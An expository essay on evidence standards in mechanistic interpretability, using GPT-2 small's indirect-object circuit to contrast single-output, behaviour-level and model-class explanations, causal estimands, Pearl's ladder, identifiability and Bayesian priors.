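# Evidence for Type-Level and Token-Level Explanations in AI Interpretability

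## Explaining one output, one behaviour or a class of models

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its explanations differ in scope: some account for a single output, some for the way one network handles a kind of input, and some for the way many networks do. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, supplies a well-known example. When it receives the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". A researcher who has looked inside the model might put forward any of these claims:

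- Certain attention heads, which are small processing units inside the model, caused it to produce "Mary" after this sentence.
- Those attention heads carry out the task of picking the right name in GPT-2 small, whatever the names and the setting.
- Language models in general pick the right name this way, using attention heads with the same roles.

Each of these claims can be true when the next is false, though they are easy to confuse. GPT-2 small could depend on these heads for this sentence and on something else for most others. It could also depend on them every time, while a model with different training data solved the task in another way.

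### What is inside a network, and how researchers intervene on it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. A language model splits its text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next piece a probability.

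GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the end of the Mary and John sentence, for example, a head may "attend" to (draw mostly on) the position of "Mary" and pass the name to the output.

Heads are large units that may do many unrelated jobs, and single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) suggests that one reason for this is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. To undo this spreading, researchers train an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active elements, called features, from a very large set. Features often correspond to something a person can recognise. "Component" here means any internal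 part that an explanation names, whether a neuron, a head or a feature.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out a behaviour. The Mary and John sentence comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which described a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In outline, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared before. Another group uses that signal to shift the last group's attention away from "John". The heads in the last group, the "name movers", copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

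Researchers support such accounts by intervening on the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. The crudest way is to set the contribution to zero, but later parts of the network may depend on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead substituted the component's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common and loses the information about which name occurs twice. Activation patching replaces a component's value on one input with its value from another. For example, a researcher can run the Mary and John sentence while giving one head the value it had on a sentence about three different people. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" then weakens, the head's original value contributed to that preference.

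### Types, tokens and the three levels

The terms for sorting the claims come from philosophy. In 1906 C. S. Peirce observed that a page may contain about twenty instances of "the", although English has only one word "the". He called the word a type and each appearance a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to a daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens. Events can also be types or tokens. When GPT-2 small produces "Mary" on one occasion, that event is a token of the type "completing such sentences with the right name".

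People who work on language models also use "token" for the pieces into which a model splits text. The "duplicate token heads" described by Wang and colleagues, for example, are heads that respond to a repeated piece of text. "Word piece" is a safer name for that unit because it leaves "token" free for the single instance. The two senses are independent, so an explanation of why a model refused one request on one occasion is about a token event even if the refusal is two hundred word pieces long.

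A token-level explanation explains one output of one model on one input. A type-level explanation explains a kind of event, and in interpretability there are two kinds of type-level explanation. A behaviour-level explanation covers how one trained model handles a distribution of inputs. A class-level explanation covers many trained models, such as all those that share an architecture or a training procedure.

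GPT-2 small either produced "Mary" on a given occasion or did not, but whether it "can do the task" depends on the distribution of inputs and on what counts as success. On over 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, the model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model reached 79.7% accuracy. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), the right name was the model's likeliest continuation only 13% of the time and beat the repeated name only 57% of the time. The 57% and 99.3% figures measure the same thing in the same model, so the difference presumably comes from the test sentences. Anyone who explains "how GPT-2 small does this" therefore has to specify which sentences they mean, because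 otherwise it is unclear what is being explained.

A class of models needs a boundary for the same reason. "Language models in general" might mean every transformer (the architecture that GPT-2 shares with most later language models), every model above a certain size, or every network trained with the same recipe from different random starting points. Researchers usually discuss claims about a class of models as claims of "universality", and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the findings on circuits as mixed. Most circuit research does not address classes of models, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) describes the usual methods as taking "one behaviour, one model at a time".

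### Events and variables

Philosophers of causation draw a second line across the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates claims about happenings, such as "The drought caused the famine", from claims about quantities or other things that can vary, such as how much someone waters a plant and how tall it grows. It reserves the word "causation" for happenings and "influence" for variables. Since either sort of claim can concern one case or a kind of case, there are four possibilities. Applied to the Mary and John sentence, they look like this:

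| | One case (token) | A kind of case (type) |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Token causation: the name movers' copying of "Mary" caused this completion. | Type causation: copying by the name movers causes correct completions in GPT-2 small. |
| Variables | Token influence: how strongly the name movers attend to "Mary" here affects how probable "Mary" is here. | Type influence: how strongly the name movers attend to the unrepeated name affects how probable that name is, across such sentences. |

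The rows are easy to confuse in practice because patching measures amounts, while people tend to report events. Suppose patching one head lowers the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 40%, and "Mary" remains the most likely word. The head influenced the probability on this sentence, but it would be odd to say it caused the model to output "Mary", since the model would have output "Mary" anyway.

The columns raise an older dispute about whether token and type causation are different relations. On a prominent view they are, and each needs its own account. Other philosophers hold that a claim like "drowsy driving causes crashes" merely generalises over particular drives and particular crashes. If they are right, a behaviour-level explanation in interpretability is a summary of token-level ones, and enough single cases would establish it. If the two relations are different, explaining many individual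 completions might still leave out whatever makes the general claim true.

Work on explaining AI systems already uses the type-token distinction. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) ask which recognisable features of an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing or fluid in a chest X-ray, make a causal difference to an image classifier's prediction. They say they chose type-level rather than token-level explanation. On their definition, one variable helps to explain another if, under suitable conditions, some intervention on the first changes the distribution of the second. They set aside a popular technique that looks for the smallest edit to one input that would flip the decision, because it works at the token level. They use "kinds of events" and "variables" interchangeably, which merges two distinctions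 that the Stanford entry keeps separate. In the table's terms, they are looking for type influence.

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, considers a job applicant called Nora who wants to know why a hiring algorithm rejected her. Kasirzadeh calls explanations that point to the features of Nora's application "feature-based token explanations", and finds that most work on explainable AI aims either to give these or to approximate the algorithm's reasoning. Kasirzadeh also wants explanations that cite the algorithm's design, such as its training data, its learning process and the quantity that training minimised. These general facts bear on every applicant, but here they are used to explain Nora's rejection. The level of an explanation depends on what it explains, so a token-level explanation may draw on facts of any generality.

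People affected by a decision tend to want token-level explanations. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, compare a cancer patient who hears that smoking causes cancer with one who hears that smoking caused this cancer. They observe that most research on causality in machine learning nevertheless concerns the general relation. The philosophical literature also calls token-level causation "singular" or "actual" causation, and type-level causation "general" or "population-level" causation.

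### Why "local" and "global" do not settle the matter

Machine learning researchers usually call explanations "local" or "global". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the standard definitions, in which a local explanation explains a single observation and a global explanation explains the entire model. The paper adds "class explanations", which concern one output label, such as "positive" for a film review, rather than a class of models.

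Local explanations are often token-level, but not always. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that "local" is a comparative term. One explanation is local relative to another if what it explains is a subset of what the other explains. An account of the gravitational pull between the Earth and each other planet is local relative to an account that covers every pair of planets, though it still covers several cases. On this definition, the explanation of a single output is the extreme case. LIME, a widely used method, varies an input slightly and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. People use it to explain individual predictions, and Reyd and colleagues count it as token-level analysis. Strictly, however, its linear model describes a small neighbourhood of inputs, so it explains a very narrow type rather than a single output.

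A local method can also support a general claim. Wang and colleagues patched one pair of sentences at a time, but they selected heads by the average change, over many sentences, in the gap between the scores of the two names. That average is evidence about how GPT-2 small handles the task. It may not hold for the sentence about Mary and John, because a head with a large effect on half the sentences and none on the rest can have the same average as a head with a moderate effect on all of them.

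On the standard definition, a "global" explanation covers only one model. Even a complete account of everything GPT-2 small does would concern a single set of weights. Neither "local" nor "global" therefore describes a claim about how language models in general solve a task. Writers also disagree about how much of the one model a "global" explanation must cover. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term for research into the roles of components across a class of decisions, which is closer to a behaviour than to the entire model.

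Some authors also conflate the scope of an explanation with its depth. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats "global" and "mechanistic" explanation as near-synonyms and leaves the justification of specific outputs to local methods. But the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues explain the mechanism behind a single output, tracing feature by feature how a model gets there from one prompt. In their example, the model completes an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", and the graph shows features for the initial letters of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding a feature that promotes "DAG". They use the term "global weights" for the connections between features that underlie mechanisms across many prompts, and report that these are often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt.

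### One standard or several

There are good reasons to expect token-level claims to be harder to establish than type-level claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts from what would have happened on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody made. In their example, showing that altering certain activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests does not show which alteration would have made it refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. They rank claims about a particular prompt as needing stronger evidence, and they regard most such claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

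Neural networks are unusually well suited to testing what caused a single output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network is a deterministic function, that researchers can intervene on any part of it with arbitrary precision, and that they can reproduce every experiment perfectly. Nobody can rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes, but anyone with the weights of GPT-2 small can rerun the sentence about Mary and John without a given attention head. In this respect, general claims seem harder to establish, because they extend to sentences nobody has tried and, at class level, to models nobody has examined.

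Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of a good explanation also fits general claims better than claims about a single output. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies match the model's real ones over some distribution of data. A claim about a behaviour includes that distribution, but for one completion it is unclear which distribution to use, or whether a match on the one sentence would be enough. It is therefore an open question whether the claim that certain heads caused this "Mary" needs the same kind and amount of evidence as the claim that they perform the task throughout GPT-2 small, or that language models in general perform it this way.

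## State the claim as a quantity that can be measured

Evidence for two claims can be compared only if each claim is definite enough to measure. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the target quantity that would settle a claim if it could be computed exactly. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research, argues that every study should be able to name its estimand in terms that do not depend on a statistical model. According to Joshi and colleagues, most interpretability papers do not state one. They report that a head "moves the name" or that a circuit "performs the task", and readers have to work out what measurement would show this to be false.

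### From "this head moves the name" to a formula

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the model's name movers. *Interpretive Validity* (2026), part of an online framework for assessing interpretability claims, distinguishes three claims people may be making when they call it that: that its activations make a causal difference to the task, that it carries out the copying step of an algorithm, or that its function is to find and copy the right name. If ablating the head harms performance, that supports only the first claim.

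To test the copying claim, a researcher would have to swap the head's values between sentences and check that the output changes as expected. For example, the researcher could run the Mary and John sentence but give the head the value it had on a sentence where the right answer is "Alice". "Alice" should then become more probable if the head copies the name. If the head does something else, "Mary" may lose probability without "Alice" gaining any.

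Any such test involves choosing a replacement for the component's value and something to measure in the output. Let $y(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $y_{h \leftarrow c}(x)$ its output on the same input when a researcher sets component $h$ to the value $c$. A claim about one output, on input $x_0$, is then

$$y_{h \leftarrow c}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

In words, the output on $x_0$ would have been different had the component had the value $c$.

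For a behaviour, let $m(x)$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the gap between the scores of the two names, and let $D$ be a distribution of inputs. The target quantity is the average effect of the replacement over that distribution:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,m(x) - m_{h \leftarrow c}(x)\,\right]$$

If $m$ is 1 when the model gives the right name and 0 otherwise, $\tau$ is the drop in accuracy that the replacement causes.

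Joshi and colleagues write the quantities for one input and for a distribution in much this way. They give no formula for a class of models, but taking the same step again produces one. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a distribution of trained models, $\tau_M$ the average effect in model $M$, and $t$ the smallest effect that would make the behaviour-level claim true. The share of models in which the claim holds is

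$$\pi = \Pr_{M \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[\,\tau_M \geq t\,\right]$$

A claim about a behaviour, rather than a single output, has to specify a distribution of inputs, and a claim about a class of models has to specify a distribution of models as well, because the result depends on both. GPT-2 small does much better on some sets of test sentences than on others, and a head's average effect may differ between them too. The average may also be the wrong quantity to measure. "This head supplies the name whenever the model gets it right" is a claim about every sentence the model gets right, so a high average would not establish it.

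A class-level claim also needs a rule for finding the component in each model, because there is no particular reason to expect head 9 in layer 9 to do the same job in a network trained from different random starting weights. If the rule is to take whichever head has the largest effect, $\pi$ could be high even if those heads worked in quite different ways. "A head that attends mostly to the unrepeated name" is a better rule because the claim could then fail.

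The formula for one output contains no distribution, but the replacement value can introduce one. Setting a head to zero, to its average, or to its value on the "Alice" sentence may give three different results for the same "Mary". The average is computed over a chosen set of other sentences, so a claim about a single completion that uses it is relative to that set.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

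The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to seeing, doing and imagining. What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question about association. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about an intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped my headache is a counterfactual question, since it concerns what would have happened had I not taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung are almost always not enough to answer questions on higher rungs.

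Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model that refuses some requests. On the lowest rung, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict refusal, usually by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on them. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

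On the middle rung, the researcher replaces the layer's activations with a fixed value $\tilde{h}$, runs the rest of the network, and compares the new refusal rate with the usual one. The new rate is written $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

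The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. The answer supports a claim about that run of the model, but applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

The ladder ranks causal questions by the kind of evidence they need, so researchers have to specify the breadth of a claim separately. The top rung concerns a single case, while the middle rung usually concerns an average over many prompts, so moving up the ladder does not make a claim more general. No rung requires a second model. Patching one model and patching fifty are both interventions, although a claim about a class of models needs something like the fifty.

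Joshi and colleagues place single-case claims at the top because of what they think it takes to answer a counterfactual. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone wants to know what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". The standard recipe has three steps:

1. Infer from the observed run whatever background factors led to it.
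2. Change the layer-5 activations.
3. Work out the new output while holding those background factors fixed.

In their view, activation patching carries out only one step, the change, and the other steps need a model of how the underlying variables interact. However, Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who fully knows a system's mechanisms can directly compute the answer to any causal question, and this may apply to anyone who has a network's weights.

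### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit to measure how often papers describe their results in terms from a higher rung than their methods. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the main methods, without formal sampling. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted a total of 186 claims, and assigned each claim two rungs, one for the method behind it and one for its wording. Probing counted as association, and patching and ablation as intervention. In the wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

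One purely conceptual claim was not scored. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%) were worded on a higher rung than their method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims, typically because researchers patched a model and then wrote about "the circuit". It was two rungs for 23, as when a probing result is reported as "the model encodes X". The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. It was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the reason.

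These figures depend a good deal on the annotator. Seven language models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, and their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5, one of the seven, had a rate of 41.9% this time. The models' agreement was 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for the rung of the wording, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second score is below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They point out that models with similar training data may agree because they share the same biases. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections for 16% of the claims, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

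The coding rules were also strict. "May encode" scored the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" counted as a claim that no other circuit exists, though the phrase may just refer to the one the researchers found. Treating 12 such conventional phrasings as harmless lowers the rate to 47.0%. The rule for "encodes" is especially doubtful, because Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, two rungs below where the audit puts it. They present the result as a measure of how easily readers could take claims too strongly, and say it does not show that the findings themselves are unreliable.

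The audit is less useful for comparing levels of explanation, because its top rung combines counterfactual claims about one prompt with statements such as "these heads perform the task", which describe a behaviour. The 53.5% therefore does not show that researchers overreach more about single outputs than about general behaviours. The score also does not measure overreach in scope. If someone patched a head on one sentence template and claimed that it "mediates" the task in all English text, the score would show no gap.

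*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports a related audit, done by human coders, of whether papers state the assumptions under which their experiments would single out the mechanism they name. One coder searched the main text of ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and publication details, so they were unlikely to find one. They also judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how their disagreements are resolved, treated a good score on some test as causal support without stating the assumptions. Lin and Liu object that this kind of validation does not identify the mechanism.

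They use the circuit for the Mary and John task as an example. The claim follows from the patching results only if the circuit includes every route by which the model picks the name, patching doesn't switch on routes that are normally idle, and the gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. These assumptions are demanding for a claim about all such sentences. For a claim about one completion, they need to hold only for that sentence, though a researcher would still need to check them there.

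### Three ways a claim can reach too far

Joshi and colleagues also list seven common gaps between what papers imply and what their evidence supports. Three concern how far a result generalizes.

The gap between local sensitivity and a global role often arises with saliency maps, which score each word piece in one input by how strongly the output responds to it. A map may highlight "not" in one film review, and a reader may conclude that the model generally relies on negation. The map measures $f(x_0) - f(x_0^{\setminus i})$, the change in the output when word piece $i$ is missing from that review, or a gradient used for the same purpose, while the conclusion is about the average of such changes over many reviews. A researcher can close this gap by repeating the measurement on inputs from a named distribution. Joshi and colleagues would also vary the baseline, which is whatever replaces the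 missing word piece, because different baselines can produce different maps for the same input.

Testing a circuit on more inputs may not show that it is unique. If intervening on a circuit changes the behaviour, then a circuit with that property exists. Calling it "the circuit" implies that there is no other, but a second one may pass the same tests on every input. Which one a search returns can depend on details such as its starting point. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several perfect circuits in one very small network. The same problem affects claims about a single output, since two complete routes may both produce "Mary". In both cases, showing uniqueness requires looking for alternatives.

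The third gap is between sufficiency and necessity. Joshi and colleagues take a typical patching result to show that changing a component is enough to shift the output on average. Calling the component necessary means that the output would have been different without it, which is the formula for one output with zero as the replacement value. A component can be sufficient without being necessary when another pathway can do the same job. Joshi and colleagues endorse a recommendation by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda to patch in both directions. The researcher puts the component's normal value into a run on a corrupted input to see whether it restores the right answer, then puts the corrupted value into a normal run to see whether it destroys the answer.

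The meaning of "necessary" also depends on the level of the claim. A head may be necessary for one particular output of "Mary", for most correct answers, or for all of them. If the model completes even one sentence correctly without the head, the claim about all correct answers is false, but the average effect over ten thousand sentences barely changes.

None of the seven gaps concerns generalizing from one model to many. Joshi and colleagues mention this only briefly, when they discuss transportability, the study of when a causal result from one setting holds in another. They ask whether a way of steering one model towards honesty would work on other models, and say that interpretability research has mostly not adopted the tools for answering such questions.

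### Whether the evidence can single out an explanation

A formula for one component's effect does not yet specify a whole explanation, which may involve many components and their roles. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose a fuller specification. Their paper starts from the finding that common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They want researchers to fix three things:

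- the questions that the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts
- the explanations that are allowed
- the measure of error

For the name-picking task, the questions might be what GPT-2 small outputs when a researcher ablates various sets of heads. The allowed explanations might be circuits. The error measure might be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

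Let $C$ be the network together with its distribution of inputs, and let $q$ be a question drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The true answer is $q(C)$, the answer that explanation $e$ gives is $S_e(q)$, and $d$ measures the error. The overall error of the explanation is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\,d\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\right]$$

The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has that error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, more data of the same kind will not break the tie.

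A small example shows how this can happen. Méloux and colleagues consider a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, each of which is sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose that both pathways deliver "Mary" to the output on every input in the distribution, and that the model needs only one of them. If the test is whether a pathway still produces "Mary" when it runs alone, A passes and so does B. "Pathway A does it" and "pathway B does it" are then equally good explanations. Removing pathways provides more to go on:

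| Pathways removed | Model's output | Prediction of "only A matters" | Prediction of "only B matters" | Prediction of "either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| A | Mary | Not Mary | Mary | Mary |
| B | Mary | Mary | Not Mary | Mary |
| A and B | Not Mary | Not Mary | Not Mary | Not Mary |

"Either is enough" gets all four cases right, while the other two explanations each get one wrong. The explanation is therefore identifiable with these questions and these three candidates. If the researcher allows only explanations that name a single pathway, the two that remain tie again, with one error each. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat identifiability as depending on the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure, as well as on the network and the behaviour.

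The same example shows that a researcher can measure a target quantity perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Removing A alone has an effect of exactly zero, but it would be wrong to infer that A plays no part. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about large effects: a component's effect on the output is identifiable, but the claim that the mechanism is located in that component is not. The formula for one output also fails here, since it is false for both A and B, although both delivered the name. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes this as a general problem with counterfactual tests, which can miss causes entirely when several are each sufficient. In such cases, the claim has to cover sets of components or use a different criterion for causation.

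A researcher can apply the three-part specification to one output by narrowing the input distribution to a single sentence. Removing pathways would still separate the explanations in the table. But on the Mary and John sentence, "this head copies the name that occurs once" and "this head always promotes 'Mary'" both predict that removing the head will make "Mary" less likely. The simplest way to tell them apart would be to test a sentence about other people. An explanation of one output doesn't need that second sentence if it mentions only the head's effect, but saying that the head copies a name is already a claim about a behaviour.

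$C$ contains only one network, so the specification must be extended to cover claims about a class of models. The claimant would have to add a distribution of networks and allow only explanations that make sense in all of them, such as "some head copies the unrepeated name" rather than "head 9 in layer 9 copies it".

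## Estimate how plausible the explanation is before testing it

Two explanations can pass the same test with the same score, yet one can be much more credible because it was more probable before the test. This prior plausibility matters most when a researcher has searched through many candidates, and when two explanations predict the same results.

### A search through 1,000 components

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change the probability of an explanation. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For an explanation $H$ and a test result $R$,

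$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 components one at a time to find the ones that matter for a behaviour, and only 5 do. The test flags 80% of the components that matter (its power) and 5% of those that don't. It will flag about 4 of the 5 that matter and about 50 of the other 995, so a flagged component has only about a 7% chance of mattering. In odds form, the prior odds of 5 to 995, or 1 to 199, are multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16 to give posterior odds of 16 to 199.

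A second, independent positive result multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 199, or about 56%. If the researcher had good reason to give a component even odds at the start, one positive result from the same test would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Correcting for multiple comparisons, which means requiring a stronger result when running many tests, lowers the false positive rate, but the resulting probability still depends on the prior.

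The 56% also depends on the two results being independent. A network is deterministic, so repeating the same ablation on the same sentences always gives the same result and adds no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). For a claim about a behaviour, the researcher can draw new sentences. This helps if the first result was an accident of the sample, but not if the ablation itself is misleading, for instance because setting a component to zero disturbs later layers. A claim about one output covers only one sentence, so the second test has to be of a different kind, such as patching in a different replacement value.

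When two explanations predict the same results, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so observing those results doesn't change the odds. If no available test can separate "pathway A does it" from "pathway B does it", any preference for one has to come from the prior.

### Priors for one output and for one behaviour

The best prior for an explanation of one output usually comes from an established explanation of the behaviour it belongs to. If earlier experiments showed that the name movers supply the name in 95% of the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right, 95% is a reasonable prior for the claim that they supplied "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. The input can change this figure. For example, an explanation that relies on detecting a repeated name is almost certainly wrong for a sentence with no repeated name.

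The prior also depends on whether the output was correct. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) measured how often circuits give the same answer as the whole model, separately for right and wrong answers. Many circuits reproduced the right answers closely but missed most of the errors. On the name-picking task, the circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors. Restoring some attention heads that the circuit had left out raised this to 75.1% on held-out sentences and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. If GPT-2 small had continued the sentence with "John", the familiar circuit would have been a poor first guess at the explanation, even though it reproduces correct answers well.

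A prior for an explanation of a behaviour can come from similar behaviours and similar models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that circuits' algorithms stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carry them out change. Someone moving from GPT-2 small to a larger model in the same family might therefore assign a fairly high prior to the claim that some heads copy the unrepeated name. The prior for the claim that one particular head does so would be much lower, near the base rate for a search through all the heads.

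### Priors for a class of models

For a class of models, priors come largely from theory about what training favours. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), for example, studies networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. It set their weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one, with a probability that fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is a measure of the function's complexity. But there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so the networks were about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. When the random weights were spread much more widely, the networks strongly favoured complex functions, so a prior of this kind depends on how the networks are set up.

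The plausibility of an explanation also depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the description of the data given the rule. A simple shortcut has a short description but leaves exceptions that have to be listed. With little data there are few exceptions, so the shortcut gives the shorter total. With more data, the list of exceptions grows until a complex rule gives the shorter total. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks changed the features they relied on in the same order as ideal compressors. The explanation "Models trained this way rely on the shortcut" could thus deserve a high prior for small training sets and a low one for large sets.

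These theories concern which function a network learns, and two networks can compute the same function in different ways. Evidence about mechanisms is more mixed. An earlier study reported that networks trained on the same modular addition problem (addition on a clock face) learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this and finds that all the architectures it examined use the same class of geometric structures. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares models trained from different random starting points and finds that their features match only after a suitable rotation of one model's activations. The claim that these models learn the same features therefore deserves a much higher prior if it allows for rotation than if it requires the same directions in activation space.

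In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from 50 random starting points per design, and GPT-2 small from five. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another model, comparing attention patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, so a claim that a particular middle-layer head recurs across models should get a lower initial plausibility estimate than the same claim about a first-layer head.

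Theory has so far given little help in setting priors about mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and that much work remains on why they form. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) cautions that a Bayesian analysis can show where a preference for simplicity enters but cannot justify it. On this view, a researcher who uses a simplicity prior should try to understand its assumptions.

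Priors matter a lot at this level because there are few independent models to test. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of the models in a class use some mechanism, and another is that half of them do. If five independently trained models all use it, the likelihood ratio is $(0.9/0.5)^5$, or about 19. That raises a prior of 50% to 95%, but a prior of 10% only to 68%. Now suppose the hypotheses are instead about how often one model uses the mechanism across sentences, and it does so on 90 out of 100. The likelihood ratio is then about $10^{16}$, which would overwhelm almost any prior if the sentences are independent observations.

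### Whether general claims start with lower priors

A general claim cannot have a higher prior probability than a particular claim it implies. For example, "The name movers supply the name in every correct completion" implies that they supplied "Mary" in this one, so the general claim can be at most as probable as the particular one.

However, most general claims in interpretability are about averages or majorities, which don't guarantee anything about a given sentence. Suppose a researcher is certain that the name movers supply the name in 80% of such sentences and knows nothing that sets this one apart. The researcher should then be certain that they usually supply the name, but only 80% confident that they supplied it here.

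An explanation of one output can also be very detailed. An attribution graph for a single prompt might have ten steps, each with its own feature. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole explanation has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. "Some head copies the unrepeated name" might have a higher prior, even as a claim about a class of models, because it doesn't specify the head, the layer or the intermediate steps. If two claims are equally detailed, the one that covers every case can't be more probable than the one that covers a single case. In practice, claims about classes are usually less detailed, so whether a claim is type-level or token-level doesn't determine its prior.

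### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Philosophers of science have proposed other marks of a good explanation besides its prior probability and its fit to the evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects these into the Explanatory Virtues Framework and argues that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true. The paper was prompted partly by a case in which two groups offered apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of how the same model solved a task.

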